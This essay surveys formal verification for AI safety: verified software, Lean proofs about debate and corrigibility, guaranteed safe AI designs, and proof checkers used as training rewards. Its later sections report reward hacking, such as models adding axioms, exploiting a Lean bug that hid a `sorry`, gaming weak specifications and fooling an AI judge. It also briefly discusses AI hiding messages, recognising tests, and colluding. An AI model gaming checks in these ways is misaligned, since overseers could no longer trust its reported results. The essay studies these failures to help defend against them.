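Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that AI could give defenders the advantage in computer security by making proofs easier to produce. Defenders are usually thought to be at a disadvantage because they have to close every hole, while attackers need only one. Patching removes one flaw at a time, but a proof rules out every flaw of a given kind, so even a cleverer attacker gains nothing by looking for them. Kathleen Fisher, who started HACMS, and Byron Cook of Amazon Web Services similarly argue in The Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update* that formal methods can harden critical infrastructure against attacks that use AI.

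The argument for verified software holds when people run the program whose properties were proved, but getting them to run it is the harder part. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had told open-source maintainers about 5,087 vulnerabilities that its models had found in their software, and it knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. Some of the reports were recent, and some fixes may have gone unnoticed. But if maintainers cannot keep up with reports of specific flaws, they will struggle to adopt rewritten or patched libraries that come with half a million lines of proof, however good the proof is.

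Attempting to verify software also helps attackers in the short run. While trying to prove the 123 libraries safe, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, which many programs use to read XML files. An attacker with a comparable model can look for bugs in open-source libraries the same way, and defenders benefit only once the fixed versions are in use.

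Attackers can also move to whatever the proof leaves out. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers bugs where software breaks its own implicit rules, for example by letting one user see another's files. These bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect, so a program proved never to crash can still be full of them. Anthropic tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best. Attackers will probably turn to logic bugs as memory errors become rarer, and proving a program free of logic bugs requires someone to write down its implicit rules. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the field but not much reassured when a system is called "formally verified", because people mean such different things by the term.

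Verification also protects whoever runs the software, whether that is a hospital, a criminal group or an AI developer whose systems outsiders want to inspect. It favours defenders only in the sense that it makes software harder to break into. That is usually good, and clearly good for protecting model weights, because a single theft is permanent even if the software is later patched.

The argument for defence is therefore strongest for small programs that many people use and rarely change, because one proof protects many users for a long time. Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends lower-risk projects on widely used code of under 200,000 lines, with concrete plans for getting the verified version adopted. It also recommends other defences that work faster and on larger systems. Funders who follow this advice should expect to spend a good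 deal on adoption, since the AI companies have shown they can produce the proofs but have less reason to help thousands of volunteer maintainers install the results.

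## Which questions about AI itself can be proved

A verified server will run a deceptive model as correctly as an honest one, so safety researchers would also like proofs about the AI itself. How far they can get depends on the question. The claim that a way of supervising AI favours honest answers is mathematical, and once someone has stated the claim formally, a kernel can check a proof of it. The claim that a particular network behaves well on every input in some set is also mathematical, but it gets much harder to prove as the network grows. The claim that an AI will not help cause a pandemic depends on facts about biology and people that nobody has written down in a formal language.

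### Theorems about oversight and training

Debate is a proposal for supervising AI on questions that people cannot answer unaided. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) describes two AI debaters who take turns arguing over whether an answer to a question is right, and a human judge who decides from the transcript. Suppose one debater claims that a calculation with a million steps ends in "yes", and writes out every step. The judge cannot check them all, but if one is wrong, the opponent can point to it, and the judge has to check only that step.

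In November 2023 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving announced a Lean proof of a theorem about such a game, in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* (2023). It has two halves:

completeness: if the claim is true, an honest debater defending it wins with probability at least 3/5

soundness: if the claim is false, an honest debater attacking it wins with probability at least 3/5

Both guarantees hold whatever the other debater does. Irving explained that 3/5 matters only because it exceeds 1/2. People can then repeat the debate and take the majority verdict, and after 101 independent debates that verdict would be right about 98% of the time. Irving called the theorem fairly simple and the paper behind it "just a baby step".

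The theorem shows that honesty is a winning strategy in the game, but not that training will produce debaters who use it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) lists further assumptions that a developer would need before relying on debate for a real system. One is that a debater cannot win with an obfuscated argument, meaning a false argument whose flaw neither debater could find in a feasible amount of computing time. Another is stability. The final answer may depend on many uncertain human judgements, and small changes in their probabilities must not flip it.

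*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives a debate protocol with worst-case guarantees, in which honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. An earlier protocol that dealt with obfuscated arguments had only average-case guarantees. The new one handles the same class of stable problems, and the paper proves that nobody can improve on it without assuming more about the human judgements.

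Some theorems allow for imperfect training. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) studies corrigibility, which roughly means that an AI lets people correct it or switch it off. The agent has separate learned components for safety and performance, and safety takes priority. If each component has a mean squared error of at most ε, and the agent's planning is within ε of the best possible, the probability of breaking any of the safety criteria stays below a known bound. The paper acknowledges that this moves the risk of reward hacking into the quality of the training data and the evaluation. That is a large concession because mean squared error is an average, so a network with a tiny error can still be badly wrong on rare inputs, which is where people would most worry about a deceptive model.

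Since 2025, researchers have used Lean to check several results loosely related to alignment. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) formalizes the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem from the 1940s, which shows that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few conditions acts as if maximizing the expected value of some quantity. The paper's claim to provide a rigorous foundation for AI alignment seems too strong, because the theorem was already accepted and the hard question is whether a given AI's preferences meet the conditions.

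*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) studies programs that can read each other's code before choosing whether to cooperate. For example, a program might cooperate only if it finds a sufficiently short proof that the other will cooperate. Two such programs can end up cooperating, which matters if AI agents that are supposed to check each other could collude instead. The Lean version adds no axioms and rests on ten trusted definitions, few enough for one careful reader to audit. The definitions behind the classification of finite simple groups, by comparison, run to thousands of lines.

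Two other papers are unusually clear about what Lean has not checked. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) uses Lean only for its formal core. Applying the theorems to a deployed agent requires further assumptions, for example that the operating system hooks catch everything the agent does. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) includes a file listing each statement Lean has not yet checked.

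These results are modest, but they might soon be much easier to produce. Theoretical alignment research was slow partly because few people could do the mathematics, and AI provers could revive it. A commenter on Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggested that AI provers could help mostly mathematical programmes such as Vanessa Kosoy's. *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026) shows what this could look like. A single GPT-5.6 Sol agent worked for about 9.5 hours on what functions attention, a central component of language models, can compute. It found a standard form for those functions, a lower bound and an exact description of one class of them. The agent worked in ordinary mathematical language, and the Lean proofs came after a separate request. People then edited the Lean code to make it readable.

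This is good evidence that AI can now do the proving, but attention and debate games already have exact definitions. Deception has no definition that most researchers accept, so a prover would have no exact statement to prove. AI provers therefore offer a second chance on questions that people have already made precise. They help much less with questions that were stuck because nobody could state them, though faster proofs may help researchers discard bad definitions sooner.

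### One network on a set of inputs

A trained network is a mathematical function, so people can try to prove things about it directly. The most common property is robustness. For a network f, an input x₀ such as a photograph, and a small distance ε, it is

for every x within distance ε of x₀, f(x) has the same label as f(x₀)

Testing cannot establish this, because there are too many values of x to check. The simplest kind of proof replaces each number with a range guaranteed to contain it, then works out the range of every later number in the network. These ranges are valid but can be wider than necessary. If x lies between 0 and 1, treating the two terms of x − x separately gives a range from −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0. The excess width also builds up across layers. If each layer doubled the width of the range, fifty layers would widen it about 10¹⁵ times, and the proof would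 establish nothing useful.

More exact methods split the problem into cases. Many networks consist of units that are either on or off, so n units give up to 2ⁿ cases. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of ACAS Xu, an experimental system that warns aircraft about collisions. It uses 45 small networks, each with 300 such units and roughly 13,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). One property was that a certain output stays within a fixed limit whenever the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Their solver had to avoid checking nearly all of the 2³⁰⁰ possible cases.

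Statistical methods can handle much larger networks because they prove less. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, using models with hundreds of millions of parameters. The guarantee applies to a vote over many noisy copies of each photograph, and it has a small probability of being wrong. It covers any change to the picture of size up to 0.5, where colour values run from 0 to 1 and size is the square root of the sum of squared changes. Spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, that is about a third of one brightness level out of 255 for each value. A person could not see such a change, and the guarantee does not cover changes large enough for a person to call the result a different picture.

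Exact verification methods are far from able to handle current language models. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used software testing tool Hypothesis, objected first that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. He added that treating a computer's rounded numbers as exact real numbers makes the conclusions irrelevant. Proponents of formal methods mostly agree. In a reply to critics, Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who has argued for provably safe AI since 2023, doubts that the approach is practical for transformers. In the same reply, Nora Ammann calls the point largely right but not central, because supporters do not plan to prove things about large models.

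Besides size, the other difficulty is specifying what to prove. It is reasonable to require an image classifier to give nearly identical pictures the same label, but nobody knows how to formally describe which prompts matter for a chatbot or which answers would be acceptable, so even a much faster verifier would still need a suitable property to check.

In the talk *Provably Safe AI* (2025), the physicist Max Tegmark proposes that a neural network write a program together with a proof, and that people deploy the program instead of the network. In late 2025 Tegmark reported that AI succeeded in 82% of such tasks in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. The success rate for automatically verifying programs had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. Models have improved a lot since then, and the proofs about Signal's code show what the method can now do. The method suits tasks that an ordinary program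 can do. Tegmark conjectures that as a network becomes more intelligent, people can extract a larger share of its knowledge as code. If that is false, the most valuable abilities will stay inside networks that nobody can verify.

### World model, specification and verifier

The most ambitious proposals aim at proofs about what an AI will cause in the world. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, proposed this for hazards that included engineered viruses. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, widened the idea into a family of designs, and ARIA first planned its Safeguarded AI programme around it. Each design has three parts:

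- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces evidence, ideally a proof, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

One example is an AI that controls an electricity grid. The world model would describe the power lines, the generators and the range of possible demand. The specification would require that no line ever carries more than its limit. The AI could choose a plan by any method, but a gatekeeper would carry out only plans that came with a valid proof, so nobody would have to understand the AI.

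The guarantee need not be absolute. If the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001, that comes to 90% after 100 steps but only 37% after 1,000. Operators would therefore prefer short plans and frequent checks, or a very accurate model.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide. For world models, the lowest level is having none, followed by a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, models that experts have fully audited, and models derived from the laws of physics. At the top level, the specification holds in every possible world, so no model is needed. The levels for specifications also start with having none, then range from human judges' impressions to a formal account of everything people might want. Dalrymple and colleagues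 argue that testing alone is not enough for dangerous systems, partly because a deceptive AI could recognize a test and behave well during it. As a comparison, they note that about a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and that the rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers understood the theory.

### Biology, people and harm

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* challenges the assumption that a proof about a model also holds in the physical world. Engineers formally verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. The proof ruled out failures caused by bugs in the program, but it covered neither a faulty transistor nor the landing itself. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so even a perfect proof about the software would not reduce the other 80%.

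Dickson's main example is a machine that makes DNA to order and comes with a proof that it cannot make anything harmful. Dickson argues that predicting exactly what a new virus would do would require simulating it in a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require data about its starting state. In 2024 Google scientists finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. Hatfield-Dodds estimated that the DNA proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

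The two replies to this are quite different. Omohundro, commenting on Ammann's post, says that nobody proposed a system to work out which DNA is safe. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine makes nothing else. The proof would then involve no biology, only software and tamper-resistant hardware, which is a hard but well-defined problem. The drawback is that researchers could not make a new sequence until the board approved it, and the board would have to judge safety without a proof.

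Ammann defends the world model itself. It need not be exact as long as it errs on the side of caution:

what can really happen ⊆ what the model allows ⊆ what the specification permits

Ammann suggests comparing every protein a virus makes with every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus in, the virus is harmless, and there is no need to simulate a whole body. Ammann accepts that the method would also reject some useful gene therapies.

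A kernel can check the second ⊆ in that line, but the first is a claim about the world that only science can support. Ammann's virus test shows how easily that claim can fail. The test covers entry through the cell surface, but Dickson had already pointed out that someone could use a gene-editing tool to insert a harmful sequence directly into human cells. A cautious model protects people only against the routes to harm that its designers thought of. Ammann would add monitors that compare events with the model's predictions and switch to a safer backup system when they disagree, which would help with slow or visible errors.

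People are harder to model than viruses. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling each person with a set of possible behaviours and proving safety for all of them. That works for a grid, where the model can let customers switch on anything their connection will carry. It doesn't work for an AI that talks to people. If the model allows a listener to do anything, it allows every kind of harm, and no proof of safety is possible. Ammann agrees that the approach is unsuitable for chatbots and for other problems that depend on what particular individuals do.

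Harm lacks a usable definition. Dickson notes that even a genuine photograph can mislead when someone shows it out of context, so nobody can say formally what counts as misinformation. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that "harm" is vague, and that a rule against giving advice the AI believes is harmful would require a reliable way to read the AI's beliefs. Ammann answers that a specification can mark out dangerous conditions for one system without defining harm in general. The proof can be narrower still, showing only that, a couple of steps from now, a simple backup controller could still bring the system back to safety.

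Ammann also considers an AI that hides a message in its answer. If a problem has many correct solutions, the AI can encode information in which one it chooses. The remedy is to require a proof that the solution is unique. The AI can then only give that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Few practical problems have exactly one acceptable answer, so Ammann offers a weaker version that limits how much information the choice can carry.

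### Whether guaranteed safe AI can compete

Hatfield-Dodds's last objection is that developers who insist on proofs will fall behind. Ordinary software will not beat machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so some AI will remain outside any proof. Replacing agents with tools that only answer questions would not last either, because anyone could turn such a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and automatically carrying out the answer.

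Omohundro replies that nobody has to give up machine learning. A powerful AI would accept formal problems and return solutions with proofs, and it would need no goals of its own. Events in 2026 support Omohundro on the price of proofs, which has fallen enormously. They also weaken Dickson's prediction that AI would help with proofs but not with modelling until it was too late. In DeepMind's work on Signal, AI wrote the specifications under one person's guidance. But Signal is software, and modelling of human biology or behaviour has not advanced comparably.

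The larger drawback is that work nobody can specify would have to stop. A reader of Ammann's post asked what fraction of economically valuable work could pass through a gatekeeper that accepts only proofs. Ammann thinks more fields are suitable than one might expect, and names electricity grids, supply chains and research processes. But most of what people ask AI to do is done in ordinary language, and a developer who limited a model to provable tasks would lose most of its users.

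Hatfield-Dodds also complained that advocates point to closed, well-understood domains when they argue that the idea is feasible, but to the dangers of advanced AI when they argue that it is important. That criticism is fair for much of the case for guaranteed safe AI, but not for Ammann, who says the approach does not solve alignment and aims to contain capable AI while people get useful results from it. Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop that drafted the 2024 paper, turned down co-authorship and called the idea vaporware. Another commenter thought "vaporware" was unfair because the paper was less than a year old and projects were under way.

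The two sides agreed on one test. Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI* (2024) prompted a discussion of possible projects, including a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds staked $10,000 against a supporter's $1,000, and wins if nobody has produced a verified design and made at least three copies of the lock by the end of 2026. If someone has, experts get until the end of 2027 to pick it. A lock is a small mechanical device with an obvious purpose, so failure on this test would be a bad sign for proofs about anything involving cells or people.

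### Two proofs about limits

People have also proved limits on what any gatekeeper can do. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) considers programs that an AI submits for approval and that must never perform a certain forbidden action. One program might search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and perform the forbidden action only if it finds one. Goldbach conjectured that no such number exists, but nobody has proved it. The program is safe exactly if the conjecture is true, so nobody can certify it today.

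The general proof replaces Goldbach's conjecture with an arbitrary calculation, so that the program is safe exactly when the calculation never ends. A rulebook that certified every safe program and no unsafe one would therefore identify every calculation that never ends, which Alan Turing's work on the halting problem shows is impossible. Anyone who watches an unsafe program run for long enough will see the violation, but a rulebook that certifies no unsafe program will always leave some safe ones uncertified. Limiting how long the program can run makes every case decidable, though a checker that is always right must sometimes take nearly that long on one program.

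A gatekeeper can still refuse any program that lacks a proof. It will then never admit an unsafe program, though it will turn away some safe ones. Pérez-Acle also ran simulations with 2.2 million random programs and found that the difficult cases come from adversaries rather than from typical programs. Omohundro points out that engineers do not have to verify arbitrary software, because they can design their systems so that a proof is possible. The theorem is therefore no obstacle to verified sandboxes or to guaranteed safe AI.

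The American standards agency NIST announced a much stronger conclusion in June 2026. It said its scientist Apostol Vassilev had proved that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, so some prompt will always make an AI disregard its rules. The proof adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no fixed set of rules can prove every truth of mathematics.

Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) considers a policy that blocks an infinite set of prompts, and a checker that looks for proofs. The theorem is that some truth about the blocked prompts has no proof the checker can accept. To show this, Vassilev uses a statement about a blocked prompt x and a number n:

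every program that outputs x is longer than n bits

Suppose the checker could prove, for some x and a large n, that no program shorter than n bits prints x. A short program could then go through all possible proofs until it found that one, and print x. Writing down n takes only about log₂ n bits, so this program would itself be shorter than n bits, which contradicts the proved statement. This argument, due to the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, is sound and well known.

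But the unprovable statement is about how far one can compress x, which has nothing to do with whether x is harmful or whether a filter would catch it. A policy that blocks every prompt containing the word "bomb" blocks infinitely many prompts, and Chaitin's argument applies to them, yet a one-line filter catches them all. Vassilev's program also goes through all the blocked prompts up to a given length, which it can do only if it can already determine which prompts the policy blocks. The theorem therefore does not imply that some prompt will evade any guardrail.

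The paper's second theorem, for systems that accept prompts only up to a fixed length, has a further gap. In one of the proof's two cases, the chosen statement is false. Vassilev counts that case as settled because the checker cannot prove the statement, but the theorem requires the statement to be true as well. A length limit allows only finitely many prompts, so a complete list of the bad ones exists in principle. Nobody could write it, because it would be far too long and people disagree about what belongs on it.

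A 2025 study that Vassilev cites supports NIST's practical advice better than the proof does. In the study, prompt-based attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time. NIST recommends that developers search constantly for new attacks, update their guardrails, and plan to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. Formal proof can help most with limiting the damage, because a verified sandbox confines an agent even when a prompt gets past the guardrails.

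## Proof checkers as a reward for training AI

Developers also use proof checkers to train AI models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. When that program is a proof checker, an attempt scores if the checker accepts it. The developer needs many formal statements for the model to prove, but no human graders or answer key. However, the model learns to produce whatever the checker accepts, which on hard problems may not be a correct proof.

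### The training loop

A typical training run repeats these steps:

1. The developer collects formal statements, mostly by autoformalization, in which an AI translates ordinary mathematics or requirements into a formal language.
2. The model writes several attempted proofs of each statement.
3. A checker tests each attempt, which earns 1 if the checker accepts it and 0 if not.
4. The developer updates the model to make accepted attempts more likely and rejected ones less likely.
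5. As the model improves, the developer drops statements it always proves and adds harder ones.

For a statement S and an attempted proof P, the reward is

R(S, P) = 1 if the checker accepts P as a proof of S, and 0 otherwise

and training looks for the model parameters θ that maximize

J(θ) = E[R(S, P)]

E is the average over the statements in the collection and over the attempts a model with parameters θ would make, so J is the share of attempts the checker accepts.

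For step 4, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, used a common method called GRPO, which compares attempts at the same statement. Each round of their training covered 256 statements, with 32 attempts at each. Apart from a rescaling, the method pushes the model towards or away from an attempt by

R − (average R for that statement)

If one attempt in 32 succeeds, training pushes the model towards it with strength 31/32 and away from each of the others with strength 1/32. If all 32 fail, the strength is zero for every attempt and the model learns nothing from them.

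This makes the signal sparse. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, gives the probability that a group of K attempts teaches the model anything. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it is

1 − pᴷ − (1 − p)ᴷ

If a model has probability p of proving a statement on each independent attempt, its chance of finding at least one proof in 32 attempts is about 97% when p is one in ten, 3% when p is one in a thousand and 0.003% when p is one in a million. Statements that the model almost never proves are useless for training, as are those it always proves. Developers therefore put a lot of effort into finding statements near the limit of what the model can do, or into breaking hard statements into easier ones.

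### From olympiad problems to verified code

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is the best-known example. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes how it learned. People had formalized far too few problems to train on, so the team adapted a Gemini model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. The model translated each problem many times, producing about 80 million formal statements. The translation took about 100,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's AI chip), more than the 80,000 used for the main stage of reinforcement learning.

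In a test on 50 olympiad problems, experts judged 60% of the translations correct. AlphaProof could still learn from mistranslated problems because they were mathematical statements too. It could learn even from false statements, since its task was sometimes to disprove a statement rather than prove it.

AlphaProof lost one point for each tactic instead of receiving the plain 1-or-0 reward, so a ten-step proof scored −10 and a shorter one scored better. It still learned only from attempts that ended in a proof or disproof verified by the checker. Its network of 3 billion parameters suggested tactics and estimated how many steps remained, and a search program used both to choose which partial proofs to extend. Another program assigned the problems, favouring new ones and those that AlphaProof solved only some of the time, and allowed more search after each failure.

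At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), AlphaProof solved three of the five problems that did not involve geometry, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. Experts had translated the problems by hand. Each solution took two to three days, during which AlphaProof trained further on variants of the problem. AlphaProof and DeepMind's separate system for geometry together scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal.

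DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, addressed the problem of sparse rewards by splitting up the problems. A general-purpose model wrote an outline of a proof in Lean, with `sorry` in place of each intermediate step, and a much smaller model proved the steps one at a time. Together, the proved steps formed a complete proof. DeepSeek paired these proofs with the general model's reasoning to make a few hundred worked examples, started training with those, and then used the 1-or-0 reward. For part of the training, the model also lost reward if its proof left out steps from its own outline. The largest version solved 88.9% of miniF2F, a set of school competition problems, and 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, which come from a difficult American competition for undergraduates.

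Results on PutnamBench then improved quickly. By December 2025, Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* had solved 637 of 672 problems, averaging about $54 and five hours per solved problem. A typical proof used about 17 lemmas. The strongest open model in March 2026 came from the Chinese delivery company Meituan. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes the model, which has 560 billion parameters and can use Lean while it translates problems, outlines proofs and completes them. The model solved 41.5% of PutnamBench.

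Meituan's team also tested general-purpose models, which did badly. Gemini 3 Pro solved 1.2% of PutnamBench in 32 attempts, and the team concluded that skill at formal proof does not readily emerge from general reasoning. A result in August soon cast doubt on that conclusion. Claude agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem using a general-purpose model, though the model's training may well have included Lean proofs.

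Verified code is harder to train on because there are fewer examples and the specifications are less reliable. Tan, a student of Tegmark's at MIT, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 618 programming tasks in Dafny. Its average reward on other tasks rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but much of the gain came from weak specifications. Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate a larger set of 2,334 tasks and kept the 1,149 with sound and nontrivial specifications. Filtering made the reward more accurate but also sparser, and on these tasks it climbed to 24.7% before falling back to 9.7%.

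In the next experiment, Tan used a larger model, with 30 billion parameters, and allowed it up to four attempts at each task, showing it Dafny's error messages after each failure. A success earned a reward of 1 on the first attempt and about 0.42 on the fourth. The share of tasks solved within four attempts rose from 5.4% before training to 31.1% afterwards. The thesis compares this 31.1% with the earlier 9.7%, but the two experiments differed in model size, number of attempts and measure of success. The rise from 5.4% is better evidence of training's effect.

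### Gains from training and gains from search

A proof checker can improve results without any training, because a program can generate many attempts and keep one that passes. It can also show the model Lean's error messages, or use Lean's results to decide which partial proofs to pursue. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) isolated this effect by leaving the model unchanged. The program proposed intermediate steps in ordinary language and tried two proofs for each. It then searched further wherever Lean accepted proofs or a second AI judgement was favourable.

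The table separates the two kinds of gain as far as published results allow. Each row compares a system with itself.

| System and test | What changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof, past IMO problems | 360 times as much search | 33.2% | 43.7% |
| AlphaProof, past IMO problems | Further training on variants of each problem | 43.7% | 58.3% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, miniF2F | 8,192 attempts instead of one | 61.9% | 88.9% |
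| Goedel-Prover-V2, PutnamBench | Guided search, with the same 32 attempts | 18 of 659 | 26 of 659 |
| LongCat-Flash-Prover, PutnamBench | Lean's error messages, within the same budget | 4.9% | 10.4% |
| LongCat-Flash-Prover, PutnamBench | Proof outlines as well | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| Tan's Dafny model, filtered tasks | Training | 5.4% | 31.1% |
| Tan's Lean system, pilot tasks | Splitting tasks and repairing proofs | 46.2% | 69.2% |

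Search helps most on hard problems. In Vamshi and Yang's study, guided search raised the success rate on miniF2F only from 82.4% to 84.2%, but it solved nearly 50% more problems on PutnamBench. With the same nominal budget, Meituan's model solved six times as many PutnamBench problems when it could outline proofs and read Lean's error messages.

Training can produce gains that search alone cannot. AlphaProof's final network solved about 30% of past IMO problems with 300 steps of search, and earlier versions could not match that even with far more. Training also reduces the computing needed later, since a better network wastes less time on bad ideas. Further training on variants of each problem added another 15 percentage points, but it took about 500 TPU-days per problem, a thousand times as much computing as the longest ordinary search.

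The two gains also reinforce each other, because proofs found by search can become training examples, as they did for AlphaProof and DeepSeek. Tan's model had error messages to learn from, but 87 of its 90 logged successes on new tasks came on the first attempt. Training with feedback had improved its first drafts but had hardly taught it to repair failed ones.

A faster or clearer checker can therefore make an existing model more capable without further training. University groups can benefit from this, whereas Hubert and colleagues think training on AlphaProof's scale is probably beyond most of them.

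### Tests, AI graders and proof checkers

Developers who train models on code use unit tests more often than proof checkers, and a model can learn to pass unit tests by hard-coding the answers. A proof-checker reward prevents this, but only for the properties that the specification requires.

AI graders can assess far more than proof checkers can, including essays, plans and conversations, which have no formal specification. But a grader's judgement can be wrong in ways that another model learns to exploit. *Gaia2* (2026) describes a training run in which an AI agent filled its answers with increasingly complicated code until the AI judge wrongly passed them. Adding a style check stopped this. *QED* (2026), about a system that writes proofs in ordinary language, reports that models sometimes changed the problem slightly, for example by strengthening an assumption, and proved the easier version.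 A proof checker can prevent this if it compares the submitted statement with the original.

Checking a proof takes little computation compared with writing one. DeepSeek's largest model wrote about 6,750 tokens per proof on miniF2F. At that length, one training round of 8,192 attempts would take about 55 million tokens. Running the tactics still takes time, so DeepMind compiled some of AlphaProof's most-used tactics to make them faster and limited how long each could run. Producing the statements to be proved took more resources than checking the proofs.

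Developers could make the signal less sparse by letting an AI grader give partial credit for a promising but incomplete proof. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) tests how well AI graders do this, using 250 pairs of formal proofs and five kinds of expert-designed errors. It concludes that formal checking must remain the final test of a proof. Vamshi and Yang found a good compromise in which an AI grader scores the intermediate steps to guide the program's search, but a proof counts only if Lean accepts it. A mistake by the grader then wastes some computing without rewarding a false proof.

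### How models game the reward

A proof checker's reward of 1 or 0 doesn't depend on flattery or style, but models have found three ways to earn it without doing the intended work.

The first is to satisfy a statement that is too easy. One of Tan's tasks was about packing cowbells, and its specification required only that the answer be at least 0. The model returned 0 and earned the full reward. Another task asked for the remaining area of a farm, and its specification contained a function that calculated the answer, so the model called that function. Dafny correctly accepted both programs because they met their specifications, but the reward had taught the model to look for loopholes instead of writing algorithms. A weak statement does less harm in mathematics, where a proof of it is still correct reasoning.

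A model can also leave the statement alone and change what surrounds it. About 80 steps into Meituan's training run, the share of accepted proofs suddenly shot up. The team's checks confirmed that the file compiled and that the theorem's text had not changed, but the model could add commands, definitions and even axioms of its own. The team wrote a stricter check that examines the structure of the whole file, and resumed training from the point where the cheating began. It then tested both versions of the model on 1,024 training problems:

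| Check | Model that learned to cheat | Model after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Lean accepts the file | 97.9% | 69.8% |
| The theorem's text is also unchanged | 97.6% | 68.6% |
| The file also passes the stricter check | 27.9% | 48.7% |

The cheating model scored much higher than the other model on the original measure, but about seven in ten of its accepted proofs were invalid by the stricter one. The fix raised the share of valid proofs within 16 training steps, though nearly a third of the files that Lean accepted still failed the stricter check.

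AlphaProof was less exposed to this. Its network could only propose tactics inside a proof, so it could not rewrite the rest of the file. Its software rejected any tactic that left a `sorry`, and a final check confirmed that each proof used only Lean's three standard axioms.

The third route is through flaws in the checking software. Ren and colleagues reported with some surprise that their smaller model solved 13 PutnamBench problems that the larger one could not. They attributed this to a technique involving cardinal numbers, which they presented as a skill discovered through reinforcement learning. Within days, Lean users found that the technique could trigger a bug. The tactic `apply?` searches the library for a useful theorem and leaves a `sorry` if it cannot finish the proof. Under certain conditions, Lean 4.9.0 did not report the `sorry` and never sent the proof to the kernel.

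The kernel would have rejected such a proof if the proof had reached it. Rute (2025) explains in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* that requesting the theorem's axioms in Lean would have exposed the problem, because Lean would have reported that the theorem did not exist. Replaying the compiled file through the kernel would have missed the problem, since the false theorem was not in the file. Another user in the same thread expected every model trained this way to use any exploit it found, and advised developers to build the safest available checks into training from the start.

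Vamshi and Yang later used Lean to list the axioms behind every proof that three models had produced. Only DeepSeek's smaller model had proofs that relied on a hidden `sorry`, and only on PutnamBench. With 32 independent attempts per problem, 4 of its 13 apparent solutions were false, and with 128 attempts, 8 of 18 were. Guided search found more real proofs but also more false ones, with 11 of 27 solutions false at the smaller budget and 19 of 44 at the larger one. Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the false proofs to the search method, which may only have been better at exploiting a tendency the model already had.

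These cases do not mean that most published AI proofs are fake. *ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu) audited all 635 proofs that DeepSeek and the makers of another prover, Kimina, had released for miniF2F. None contained a `sorry`, though eleven of Kimina's relied on compiled code. The audit raised more doubts about the formal statements than about the proofs. For 15.2% of DeepSeek's test problems, a text-similarity program flagged the formal statement as not matching the original problem. This test is crude, but the figure is close to the rate that human experts found in other work.

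Proof hacking can be easier to detect than other kinds of reward hacking, because a formal proof can be rechecked with stricter software at any time, and the result doesn't depend on anyone's judgment. When a model fools an AI grader or a person, there may be no better judge available to discover it. Rute's thread and Vamshi and Yang's audit both relied on rechecking proofs. But rechecking after training doesn't undo what the model has learned, and a developer who finds the problem then may have to repeat much of the training.

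### When honest proofs are rare

A checker that is almost perfect can still give misleading results on very hard problems. Let p be the probability that an attempt is a correct proof, and q the probability that it is a flawed proof that the checker accepts anyway. All other attempts fail. The share of accepted proofs that are flawed is then

q / (p + q)

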